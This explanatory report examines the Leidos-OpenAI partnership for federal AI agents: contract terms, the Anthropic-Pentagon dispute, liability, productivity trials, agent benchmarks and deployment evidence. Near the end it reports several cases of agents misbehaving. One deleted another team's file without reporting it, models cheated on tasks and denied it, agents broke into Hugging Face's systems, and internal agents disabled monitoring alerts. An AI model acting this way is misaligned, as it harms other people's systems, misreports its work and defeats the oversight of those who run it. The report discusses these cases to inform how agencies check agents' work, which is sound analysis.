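Testing is also harder than in the VA case, where an expert can check whether a summary left out a hearing test. There is no correct order for 10,000 people until the agency decides which factors should count. The agency could at least test for wrong identities, old addresses and US citizens on the list, and check whether the agent ranked people from one country higher for no valid reason.

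The person affected would have much less chance to object. The agency could decide that an appeal before an arrest isn't "appropriate", since a warning would help people avoid arrest. After the arrest, an immigration judge can decide whether the law allows the government to deport the person, but that is a different question from whether the ranking was fair. Vought also stated that M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so a person couldn't sue just because the agency had skipped its tests. They would need another legal basis, such as the Constitution or privacy law.

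Leidos has supplied vehicle scanners to Customs and Border Protection, and its parent agency, the Department of Homeland Security, could in principle order an AI agent under an existing contract. But inspecting vehicles is a different job from choosing whom to arrest, and no public evidence shows that Leidos uses OpenAI's models to make arrest decisions. Neither company mentioned immigration enforcement in January. Homeland Security has to publish an AI inventory, which is the first place to check for such a use.

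### OpenAI's usage policies

OpenAI's own usage policies, published in October 2025, prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review, including medicine, essential government services, law enforcement and migration. OpenAI also prohibits using its services for national security or intelligence purposes without its approval.

These limits restrict the two agents above less than they might seem to. A claims officer who approves every summary, or an immigration officer who approves every visit, could technically provide the human review. OpenAI also bans some kinds of profiling, such as predicting crime solely from someone's personal traits. That could rule out a ranking based on nationality and age but would probably allow one based on court orders.

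If an agency buys ChatGPT directly, it can accept OpenAI's policies as part of the deal, so far as federal law permits. If Leidos holds the API account, Leidos accepts the policies instead, and the agency isn't bound by them unless Leidos puts the same limits into its own contract with the agency. OpenAI could respond to a violation by cutting off Leidos, which would stop the agency's system, but OpenAI would have little direct claim against the agency. If the model runs in Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, that company's terms also apply, and OpenAI may not be able to see how customers use the model.

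According to Wiley, the GSA clause takes precedence over any conflicting contractor policies or terms of service. An early draft would have given the government a licence to use AI systems "for any lawful Government purpose", which could have overridden many of OpenAI's limits. GSA dropped that licence in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Unless GSA restored it in the final version, a ban on a particular use may not conflict with the clause.

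### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon took a harder line in January 2026, the month of the Leidos announcement, when Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the appeals court's account of what followed.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using its AI, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". It refused on 26 February. The following week, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days (by 2 September).

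The government's first orders went much further. They told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from any business with Anthropic, including non-military business, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A company like Leidos, which earns almost half its revenue from defence and intelligence work, would have had to drop Anthropic entirely.

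Anthropic sued over its designation as a supply chain risk in two courts, under different laws, and received different rulings. By April, contractors couldn't use Claude for Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, according to MeriTalk. In August, the California court ruled against the government. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation".

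On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it wouldn't perform tasks the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering its options.

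On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed similar rulings before. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, list the case as still open in November. For now, a contractor that builds an AI agent for the Pentagon has to use a model from a company other than Anthropic.

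The majority's reasoning could create problems for other suppliers too. OpenAI also changes its models and safety filters regularly, so the Pentagon could in principle have the same fear about OpenAI. Leidos therefore has a practical reason to reduce its dependence on OpenAI by designing agents that work with several models.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own deal for classified work on 27 February, the day Hegseth's deadline expired. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes", the principle Anthropic had rejected, but described three limits that ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. In early March, after criticism, it added language barring intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said that intelligence agencies within the department, such as the National Security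 Agency, would need a separate change to the contract.

Parts of the published wording are weaker than a simple ban. For example, it bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or department policy requires human control, so the limit could shrink if the policy changed to require less control. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed. It also said that it would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its safety systems and have its own security-cleared staff involved.

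OpenAI's reply may soon matter in practice because the Pentagon is due to update its main policy on autonomous weapons. The update results from NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security that President Trump issued in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). The memorandum also tells agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy, so a supplier that strictly enforces its limits could put its contracts at risk.

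OpenAI published only extracts from the agreement, so outsiders can't check how the rest of the contract affects those extracts. There is also no public evidence that the terms extend to Leidos. If the Pentagon required "any lawful use" in a contract with Leidos, Leidos would need the same permission from OpenAI. Otherwise, Leidos could promise the Pentagon uses that OpenAI hadn't permitted.

### The surveillance objection

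Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best argument for a contractual ban when he refused Hegseth's demand. The government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, and analysts could never read them all, but AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. A promise to use AI lawfully therefore doesn't prevent mass surveillance if the law doesn't yet account for what AI can do.

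Civil liberties groups share the concern. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked to support Anthropic in court in their *Brief as Amici Curiae in Support of Preliminary Relief* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that NSPM-11 pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

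The government says elected leaders and the law, rather than a supplier, should set these limits. According to MeriTalk, acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote in April that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". In *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House promises controllable AI systems with clear accountability under the constitutional chain of command.

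Blanche has a point about who should decide military policy, because a company can change its terms whenever it likes and voters can't remove its chief executive. But the law still has the gaps Amodei described. Congress could close those gaps by requiring a warrant for purchased data, which would protect people regardless of which company supplied the model.

### Who is liable

Someone harmed by an agency's decision would normally first appeal the decision or sue the agency. Suing for money is difficult because the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue over federal employees' negligence, excludes independent contractors' negligence and many policy choices. Veterans generally have to challenge benefits decisions through a special appeals system. In some cases, people might be able to sue Leidos directly, but the company may have a defence if it followed the government's specifications.

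The agency could then try to recover its own losses from Leidos, and Leidos from OpenAI. For the medical summary agent, responsibility might divide like this:

| What went wrong | Who should have prevented it | What the VA could do |
|---|---|---|
| The model invented a diagnosis | Leidos through its checks, and the VA through its tests | Claim against Leidos if the contract sets an accuracy standard |
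| The search tool opened another veteran's file | Leidos | Claim against Leidos for breach of contract |
| OpenAI updated the model and the summaries got worse | Leidos by reporting the change, and the VA by monitoring | Suspend the agent, if the GSA clause applies |
| A claims officer approved a bad summary without reading the file | The VA | Correct the decision and retrain the officer |

OpenAI doesn't appear in the middle column because the VA would have no contract with it in this arrangement. Leidos might have a claim against OpenAI, but software suppliers commonly limit their liability to about a year's fees. In the earlier example of a $12 million job with $0.3 million of AI costs, such a limit would leave Leidos to cover almost all of a large loss.

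GSA's June draft tied subcontractors' duties to their roles, such as developing the model. Will quotes an objection from Bruce Andrews of the chipmaker Nvidia: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." GSA adopted that approach for subcontractors, but Leidos would still answer to the agency for a model it doesn't control. In OMB's M-26-04, Vought partly conceded this problem, acknowledging that when an agency buys through an intermediary, what it can learn or change depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate.

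GSA kept the prime contractor responsible but softened some of the terms. Will reports that Leidos or any other prime contractor must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. If the government ends an order because of the contractor's failure, its liability for the cost of removing the AI is capped at 25% of the order's value, which would be $3 million on a $12 million order. A GSA spokesperson said the changes would clarify contractors' obligations and make the clause more commercially workable.

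Making the prime contractor responsible is reasonable, because the agency then has one company to call and Leidos has a reason to choose its suppliers carefully. This works less well if Leidos can't get the information it needs from OpenAI. An agency could address that risk before signing by asking to see the parts of the agreement between Leidos and OpenAI that cover model changes, errors and cooperation in an investigation.

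## How well does AI do this kind of work?

Neither OpenAI nor Leidos has published an evaluation of the partnership, and it appears that no agency or auditor has either. The closest evidence comes from trials of chatbots in government offices and from tests of AI agents. Staff in the office trials mostly used the chatbots to write emails and summarise meetings. The agent tests involve longer and harder tasks, but they don't use an agency's records or rules.

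Office staff generally say chatbots save them time, though there is little evidence that their departments get more done. Agents have improved very quickly over the past year, but even the best still fail often enough that a person has to check their work.

### Trials in government offices

Pennsylvania gave ChatGPT Enterprise to about 175 state employees. They were volunteers who didn't represent the wider workforce, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Lessons from Pennsylvania’s Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025). The state estimated from exit surveys that participants used ChatGPT for 35 minutes a day and saved 95 minutes a day, according to Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania governor says AI has ‘real promise’* (2025).

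If the 95 minutes is a net saving, ChatGPT let people do 130 minutes of work in 35. They most often used it to draft emails and other text, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so a saving that large is possible on some days. But people can't easily judge how long an email would have taken them without help.

The North Carolina Department of State Treasurer ran a similar pilot and surveyed participants before and after. Its report, *Lessons from NC Treasurer's Office Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025), puts the average time saved at 30 to more than 60 minutes a day.

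The British government has published results from larger trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside programs such as Word and Outlook that relied largely on OpenAI's models. In the *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, 12 organisations gave Copilot to 20,000 staff. Two of the 12 published their own evaluations: the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) and the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025).

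| Trial | Participants | Comparison group | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth of Pennsylvania | About 175 volunteers, of whom 136 gave feedback | None reported | Exit surveys | 95 minutes a day saved |
| NC Department of State Treasurer | Public employees in the treasurer's pilot | None reported | Surveys before and after | 30 to 60+ minutes a day saved |
| UK government | 20,000 staff in 12 organisations | None | Staff's own estimates | 26 minutes a day saved |
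| Department for Work and Pensions | 3,549 office staff, of whom 1,716 answered | 2,535 staff without Copilot | Surveys, adjusted for job, background and attitude to AI | 19 minutes a day saved |
| Department for Business and Trade | 1,000 staff, about a third of whom kept diaries | A few colleagues without Copilot | Diaries, interviews and observed tasks | Small savings on most tasks, no evidence of higher productivity |

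Trials with stricter methods found smaller savings. The trials used different tools and people, so they aren't directly comparable, but this pattern is what one would expect if keen volunteers overestimate how much a new tool helps them.

The UK government's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks* puts the savings from a 20,000-person trial at nearly two working weeks per person per year. That would be a large gain, but the figure relies on self-reports from staff, and there was no comparison group.

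The Department for Work and Pensions improved on this by also surveying staff who didn't have Copilot. It still couldn't rule out that the two groups differed from the start, because licences went to people who asked early or were nominated by colleagues, and it had no measurements from before the trial. Users also said the quality of their work improved, but the department didn't measure this objectively.

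The 19-minute figure is also hard to interpret. The department reported larger savings on two individual tasks, 26 minutes on searching for information and 25 on writing emails, so the 19 minutes may be an average per task across the eight it asked about.

More importantly for Leidos, the department left its frontline staff out of the trial. Nobody in a jobcentre had a licence, so the results provide very little evidence about whether AI helps with the department's mission.

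The Department for Business and Trade was stricter about what counted as a time saving. If someone threw away Copilot's output, or did a task only because Copilot was available, the department counted the time as lost. Copilot still saved a little time on most types of task, but scheduling and making images took longer with it.

In the only direct measurement of work in these trials, the same department watched six people do tasks with Copilot and five do them without it. The Copilot users made slides more than seven minutes faster on average, but the slides were worse and needed correcting, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*. Eleven people are too few to support firm conclusions. Colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement in the users' productivity, although a difference of a few minutes a day would be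 easy to miss.

Programmers in a separate British trial of AI coding assistants reported larger time savings, averaging 56 minutes a day, according to Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*. The trial's report warned that some savings might overlap and that optimism might have inflated the answers. This trial is the closest match to Leidos's internal use of the API, but it is not a close match for an agent that handles claims.

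All of these trials are also old by AI standards. The Copilot trials began in 2024, and today's models are much better, so a new trial would probably find that a chatbot can do more. But it would be just as hard to show that an agency benefits. For example, saving a caseworker 20 minutes a day on emails would make their day easier, but it wouldn't shorten the queue if claims spend most of their time waiting for a medical examination.

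### What the government's auditor found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has studied how agencies use and buy AI, but these studies don't test how well the AI performs. For example, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that agencies' use of generative AI increased ninefold between 2023 and 2024.

GAO's *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026) is more relevant to the partnership. GAO distinguishes between cases where an agency seeks AI and those where industry proposes it. Keesing's description of building solutions "in anticipation" of customers' needs fits the second kind.

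Some officials at the Defense Department, Homeland Security, GSA and the VA told GAO they had trouble finding technical experts, such as data scientists, to evaluate contractors' proposals, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026). They also found the costs of AI hard to understand. GAO listed continuous testing as another challenge.

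If Leidos gives an impressive demonstration, an agency without experts who can evaluate the system may have to rely on Leidos to say how well it works. Sharing results would help, because agencies could learn which agents had failed elsewhere. Any independent evaluation of a Leidos agent would most likely appear in a GAO audit or a report by an agency's inspector general.

### How good are agents?

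The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects. It measures how often an agent's work is at least as good as that of the professional who was paid to do the project. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

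So within about a year, the best result went from one project in 40 to two in five. The OpenAI model in that comparison still fell short of the professional on about four projects in five. (GPT-6.2 Astra is newer.)

An agent might do considerably better on an agency's routine cases. A freelancer usually does a project once, but a depot checks thousands of late deliveries, so an integrator can find and fix the agent's common mistakes. However, the index doesn't test whether an agent can handle old databases, missing records or an agency's unwritten habits.

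The research group Epoch AI ran a test closer to what an agency should do. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

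GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general benchmarks. An agency therefore can't assume that a model that ranks well on general benchmarks will suit the job. A contractor working for the Pentagon can't currently choose Claude, which makes it more important to know where OpenAI's models are weak.

Epoch also found that the models relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the main findings and preferred their own output to better human work. Developers sometimes have a model grade an agent's drafts to save reviewers work. The models' preference for their own output is a good reason to compare those grades with a human expert's before trusting them.

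### Small errors over ten steps

An agent can be very reliable at each step and still get many cases wrong. Suppose it takes ten steps to finish a case, and an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. To find the chance that all ten steps succeed, multiply the reliability of one step by itself ten times:

| Reliability of each step | Chance that all ten succeed | Cases with an error, out of 10,000 |
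|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.98¹⁰ = 82% | About 1,830 |
| 99.5% | 0.995¹⁰ = 95% | About 490 |

At 98%, nearly one case in five reaches the reviewer with at least one error. The reviewer has to check every case thoroughly, so the agency may save little time. At 99.5%, about one case in 20 has an error. That is far better, but a reviewer who has just approved 19 good cases may not look closely at the next one.

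Checks along the way can help as much as a better model. If ordinary software catches three out of four errors as they happen, and the agent then corrects them, a step's success rate rises from 98% to 99.5%. In the hydraulic valve case, the software could confirm that the agent had searched for the right part number before it drew any conclusion from the results. The human reviewer could then concentrate on questions that software can't settle, such as whether a letter amends the contract.

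Real errors aren't independent. A badly scanned contract might cause mistakes at several steps of the same case, so fewer cases would have errors than the table shows. Some mistakes also don't affect the final answer. The reliability figures here are assumptions, and neither company has published any for an agent used at a federal agency. Leidos could measure reliability by having experts check each step in a sample of an agent's logs.

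### Looking for something rare

Tanner said Leidos was using AI to help detect deepfakes, and Keesing suggested "issue detection" as a use for agencies. Both tasks probably involve finding a few bad items among many good ones, which is harder than a detector's accuracy suggests.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine items. An agency uses it on 10,000 items, of which 1% are fake:

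| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Genuine | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The detector raises 590 alarms, and only 16% of them are correct. There are 99 genuine items for every fake, so even a small error rate on genuine items produces many false alarms.

An agency should ask how many fakes the detector misses and how many of its alarms are false on items like the agency's own, because overall accuracy can mislead. A salesperson could truthfully call this detector 95% accurate, since it classifies 9,500 of the 10,000 items correctly, but a program that called every item genuine would be 99% accurate and catch no fakes.

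The detector is still useful if people check the items it flags. At ten minutes per item, checking all 10,000 would take about 1,670 hours. Checking only the 590 flagged items would take about 98 hours and find 95 of the 100 fakes. An agent that automatically held every flagged delivery would delay 495 genuine ones to stop 95 fakes.

Reviewers may also get used to dismissing alarms when about five out of six are false. The agency can measure this by adding known fakes and counting how many the reviewers catch.

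The most useful way to improve the detector is to reduce false alarms. Catching 99% of fakes instead of 95% would add only four true alarms. Cutting the share of genuine items wrongly flagged from 5% to 0.5% would remove about 445 false alarms, and roughly two-thirds of the remaining alarms would be real.

### Agents that cheat

Agents' work needs checking for cheating as well as honest mistakes. Agents sometimes cheat, for example, by following an instruction literally in a way that defeats its purpose. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks.

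*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space on a shared system. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Similarly, an agent told to shorten the queue at a benefits office might close claims that it hadn't resolved.

OpenAI did well in December 2026 results on how often AI agents cheat. Its GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, compared with 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Google's models ranged from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so knowing which company made a model isn't enough to predict its rate.

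Even 0.8% would mean 80 cases in 10,000 if the rate held for an agency's work. It might not hold, because an AI agent's behaviour depends heavily on its instructions, its tools and what signals that a task is finished.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that five leading models all cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). This doesn't contradict Gray Swan's results, since the tasks were different and even a model that rarely cheats would count as having cheated. It does mean that reviewers shouldn't rely on asking an agent whether it followed the procedure, since the record of its tool calls is better evidence.

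### The July 2026 incident

During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident involved the same supplier that Leidos uses and, in part, a model that agencies later used. But the agents were not working for a government customer, so the incident isn't evidence of how a Leidos system would behave.

No agency is publicly known to have suspended its use of OpenAI's models because of the incident. Later that month, the Department of Health and Human Services received GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, according to Nextgov/FCW. In September, GSA agreed to the new OneGov deal, which runs to the end of 2028.

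About two weeks after that deal, OpenAI disclosed that its models may also have gone after government websites (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites*). Former officials and security experts had already warned that AI could accidentally break into federal systems, and named old systems, contractors and agencies' own adoption of AI as possible ways in (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*). A project in which Leidos connected an AI agent to an agency's old databases would involve all three.

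California sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misleading the public about their safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. He also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

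OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company said it had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports on what happened. The lawsuit doesn't ask the court to end any federal contract, but if the state wins, an order changing how OpenAI develops and tests models could affect when agencies receive new ones.

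Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This matters for agencies because a reviewer can rely on an agent's log only if the log is complete. An agency could require Leidos to store the log where the agent has no permission to change it, and to stop the agent automatically if new entries fail to arrive.

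## What has been deployed since January 2026?

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that a federal agency is using a system that Leidos built with OpenAI's models. Leidos has won government work that involves AI, and many agencies have given their staff ChatGPT, but neither company has announced an agency system that involves them both. One could still exist without public evidence, because the records that should show it have large gaps.

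In January, FedScoop described the partnership's aim as AI "for specific missions at federal agencies". ChatGPT accounts that agencies bought through OneGov therefore don't count as results of the partnership, and neither do Leidos AI projects that use another company's model.

### Where a deployment would show up

Agencies' AI inventories would be the most useful source, because an entry can describe what the AI does and who supplied it. But agencies may update their inventories only once a year, so an agent deployed in the spring might not appear for months. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which account for 49% of Leidos's revenue, also don't have to publish inventories. Even complete inventories would therefore cover at most the company's work for other US government customers, which brings in about 38% of its revenue.

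Spending records have a different weakness, which is that an order to Leidos for "software maintenance" might include OpenAI's models without mentioning them. A search for Leidos would return that order among many others, with nothing to mark it as an AI project. The Pentagon's contract notices are also brief and rarely specify which supplier's software a contractor will use.

As far as public reports show, nobody has found an inventory entry or contract record that names both companies. A line-by-line check of the inventories and spending records would give stronger evidence and would be worth doing when agencies publish their next inventories.

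Neither company appears to have announced an agency customer for the partnership in its newsroom, although both usually publicise government work. Leidos, for example, announced three military awards in eight days in October 2026. But a customer can ask a contractor not to disclose a project, and a classified project may never be announced.

### What Leidos told investors

Tom Bell, Leidos's chief executive, discussed AI on the February earnings call, apparently without naming OpenAI. On the August call, neither Bell nor the finance chief, Chris Cage, named OpenAI, but Bell called CoreWeave "a major partnership". Timing may explain some of the difference, since Leidos had announced the CoreWeave agreement only five days earlier and the OpenAI partnership was six months old. None of the ten analysts who asked questions in August brought up AI. They asked about veterans' medical examinations,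 cash flow and weapons orders.

This silence proves very little, because an early AI project would be too small to mention. Leidos took in $4.56 billion that quarter. If an agency had paid it $2 million for a pilot that quarter, the payment would have been about 0.04% of its revenue. Bell spent his time on larger deals, such as an agreement worth more than $1 billion to deliver 3,000 low-cost munitions by 2030. We can conclude only that the OpenAI partnership probably wasn't yet important to Leidos's finances.

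Bell also described a pilot called My Service Treatment Record, which Leidos is developing with the Department of War and the VA. He expects it to become "a significant business driver". Bell didn't mention AI when he described the pilot, so it's unclear whether it uses OpenAI's models, though language models could plausibly help with medical records.

Leidos reported its third-quarter results in early November. *Leidos (NYSE:LDOS) Shares Gap Down* (Sanders, 2026) lists the main company news that week, including higher earnings, a better forecast for the year, a larger dividend and plans to produce thousands of cruise missiles. The list doesn't mention AI, but a short stock-market summary may omit topics discussed on the earnings call. No free transcript of the call seems to be available, so it is unclear whether anyone mentioned OpenAI. A reader with access to a paid transcript service could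 check by searching for the name.

### Three awards in October

The October awards are the best places to look for AI in Leidos's recent government work, but Leidos mentioned AI in the description of only one of them:

| Customer and announcement date | Task | Value | AI mentioned in the description of the work? | Model supplier named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Command, 21 October | Help plan, coordinate and conduct cyber operations | $160 million over five years | No | No |
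| Defense Logistics Agency, 22 October | Improve and support the Pentagon's property management system | Up to $95 million over five years | Yes | No |
| Cyber Command, 28 October | Develop a platform for planning cyber missions | $99 million | No | No |

The logistics contract most closely resembles the supply chain monitoring that the companies discussed in January. Leidos plans to apply "AI-driven automation", cloud computing and modern programming methods to the property system. It expects to deliver software faster, streamline processes and keep the system secure and reliable.

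That could describe two different projects. Leidos's programmers might use a coding agent to update the system more quickly, which would give the clerks who track government property better software but no AI model to use themselves. Or Leidos might put an agent into the system to do some of the clerks' work, such as finding records that don't match. "Accelerate software delivery" fits the first project better, while "streamline processes" could mean either.

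In the announcement, the words "AI-driven automation" are linked to an article about Leidos's work with another company, Rune, on AI-enabled logistics for military operations in the Indo-Pacific. The link doesn't show that Rune's software is part of the property contract, but since Leidos has other partners for AI in logistics, one can't assume that the AI in this project comes from OpenAI.

The $95 million is also a maximum. The contract has a base year and four optional years, ending in August 2031, and the Defense Logistics Agency can decline the optional years. Spread evenly over five years, the maximum would be $19 million a year, or about 0.1% of Leidos's annual revenue. Some of that would presumably pay for ordinary maintenance, and Leidos didn't say how much would go to the AI.

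Under the larger Cyber Command award, Leidos will help coordinate offensive and defensive operations, analyse new threats and defend the Department of War's network. Some of the work will go to Kudu Dynamics, a cyber company. When Leidos bought Kudu in 2025, it said the purchase would help advance Leidos's AI for military cyber operators. AI may play a part in the Cyber Command work, but Leidos doesn't mention it in its description of the award.

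Kudu also built the planning platform covered by the third award. The platform combines separate tools so that operators can plan, carry out and assess a cyber mission in one place. The $99 million comes through an "other transaction" agreement and pays for continued development of the prototype.

Of the three projects, this one has the clearest evidence that a new tool is already in use. Jason O'Connor, the president of Leidos's intelligence business, said Leidos had given cyber operators the platform and that the platform had shortened planning to "less than 24 hours in some cases". He didn't say how long planning took before or how many cases took less than 24 hours, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

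Leidos designed the platform to connect to other companies' technology. It could later include a model from OpenAI or from one of OpenAI's competitors. If the platform runs on classified networks, which seems likely for military cyber planning, the public might never learn which model it uses.

Leidos has reasons to avoid relying on OpenAI alone. In August, Bell called the Pentagon's dependence on proprietary software "a huge issue" and praised Leidos engineers for building open connections between different companies' systems at an Army hackathon. In November, Leidos launched HeadWay Dispatch, a product for overseeing AI agents from different vendors, which suggests it expects its customers to use several vendors.

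### Chatbots at the Office of Personnel Management

Access to general chatbots has spread much faster. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, gives its staff ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude. In September, OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said that more than 70% of staff actively use at least one language model (Jamison, 2026, *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement*).

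That is a high rate of adoption, but it covers all four tools, and Starr didn't give a separate figure for ChatGPT. The figure also doesn't show how often people use the tools or how much work they save. It dates from the last weeks of the one-dollar deal, so OPM may since have become less keen on heavy use.

OPM surveyed its staff in June and calculated a "net promoter score" for its AI tools, which is normally the percentage of people who would strongly recommend a product minus the percentage who are unenthusiastic. The tools scored 17.9 on a scale from −100 to 100. The two highest scores came from the director's office (95.7) and the human capital office (64.1), so many staff elsewhere in OPM must have been much less impressed.

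Some uses go beyond emails and summaries. One employee is using AI to sort thousands of pages of training material while OPM combines 119 human resources systems into one. Other staff have used it to build internal dashboards and rewrite the software that the retirement contact centres use to manage customer enquiries.

The retirement project is especially relevant to Leidos because an agency might hire an integrator to rewrite its contact-centre software, and these contact centres are part of OPM's mission, since paying federal pensions is one of its main jobs. OPM's own staff apparently did the work with general AI tools. Jamison doesn't report which tool they used or whether the new software works better, so this isn't evidence for OpenAI's models in particular. The new software also may not contain an AI model.

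Starr wants to keep offering several tools so that vendors "compete for our business every day". An employee who dislikes one chatbot's answer can easily paste the question into another chatbot, but changing the model inside an agent is harder because someone has to retest the agent.

Integration takes much longer than handing out accounts, so the Leidos partnership could be going well and still have no large system in use after ten months. A small pilot under an existing contract could have happened by now, and outsiders could easily have missed it.

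### Which claims have support

In the table below, "confirmed" means that the agency or company involved has publicly said the claim is true. "Plausible" means that known facts make the claim reasonably likely, but nobody has confirmed it. "Unsupported" means that there is no public evidence for the claim, though it could still be true.

| Claim | Status | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
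| OPM staff use AI chatbots, and ChatGPT is one of those available | Confirmed | Usage figures for each tool would show how much of this is ChatGPT |
| Leidos has a contract to apply AI to the Pentagon's property system | Confirmed | The contract's description of the work would show what the AI does |
| Leidos programmers use OpenAI's tools when they work on government software | Plausible | A statement from Leidos or the customer |
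| An agency has seen a demonstration or run a small pilot of a Leidos agent that uses an OpenAI model | Plausible | An inventory entry or a statement from the agency |
| OpenAI's models are part of the property system or the Cyber Command work | Unsupported | Contract documents that name the model supplier |
| The partnership processes veterans' claims or trains FEMA staff | Unsupported | Entries in the VA's and Homeland Security's inventories |
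| The partnership runs OpenAI's models on air-gapped systems | Unsupported | A statement from either company, if the work isn't secret |

The claim about programmers is plausible because Leidos said in January that thousands of its employees use OpenAI's tools every day, and much of the company's work is government software. Some of those employees very likely work on an agency's systems, though some customers may forbid them to use AI on their code.

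The property system is probably the best place for an outsider to start. Leidos has said it will use AI there, and the system tracks ordinary government property, so at least some of the contract should be unclassified. An outsider could request the description of the work and any list of approved AI products from the Defense Logistics Agency under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency might withhold parts as commercially sensitive, but even a heavily redacted copy could show whether the AI is for Leidos's programmers or for the people who use the system.
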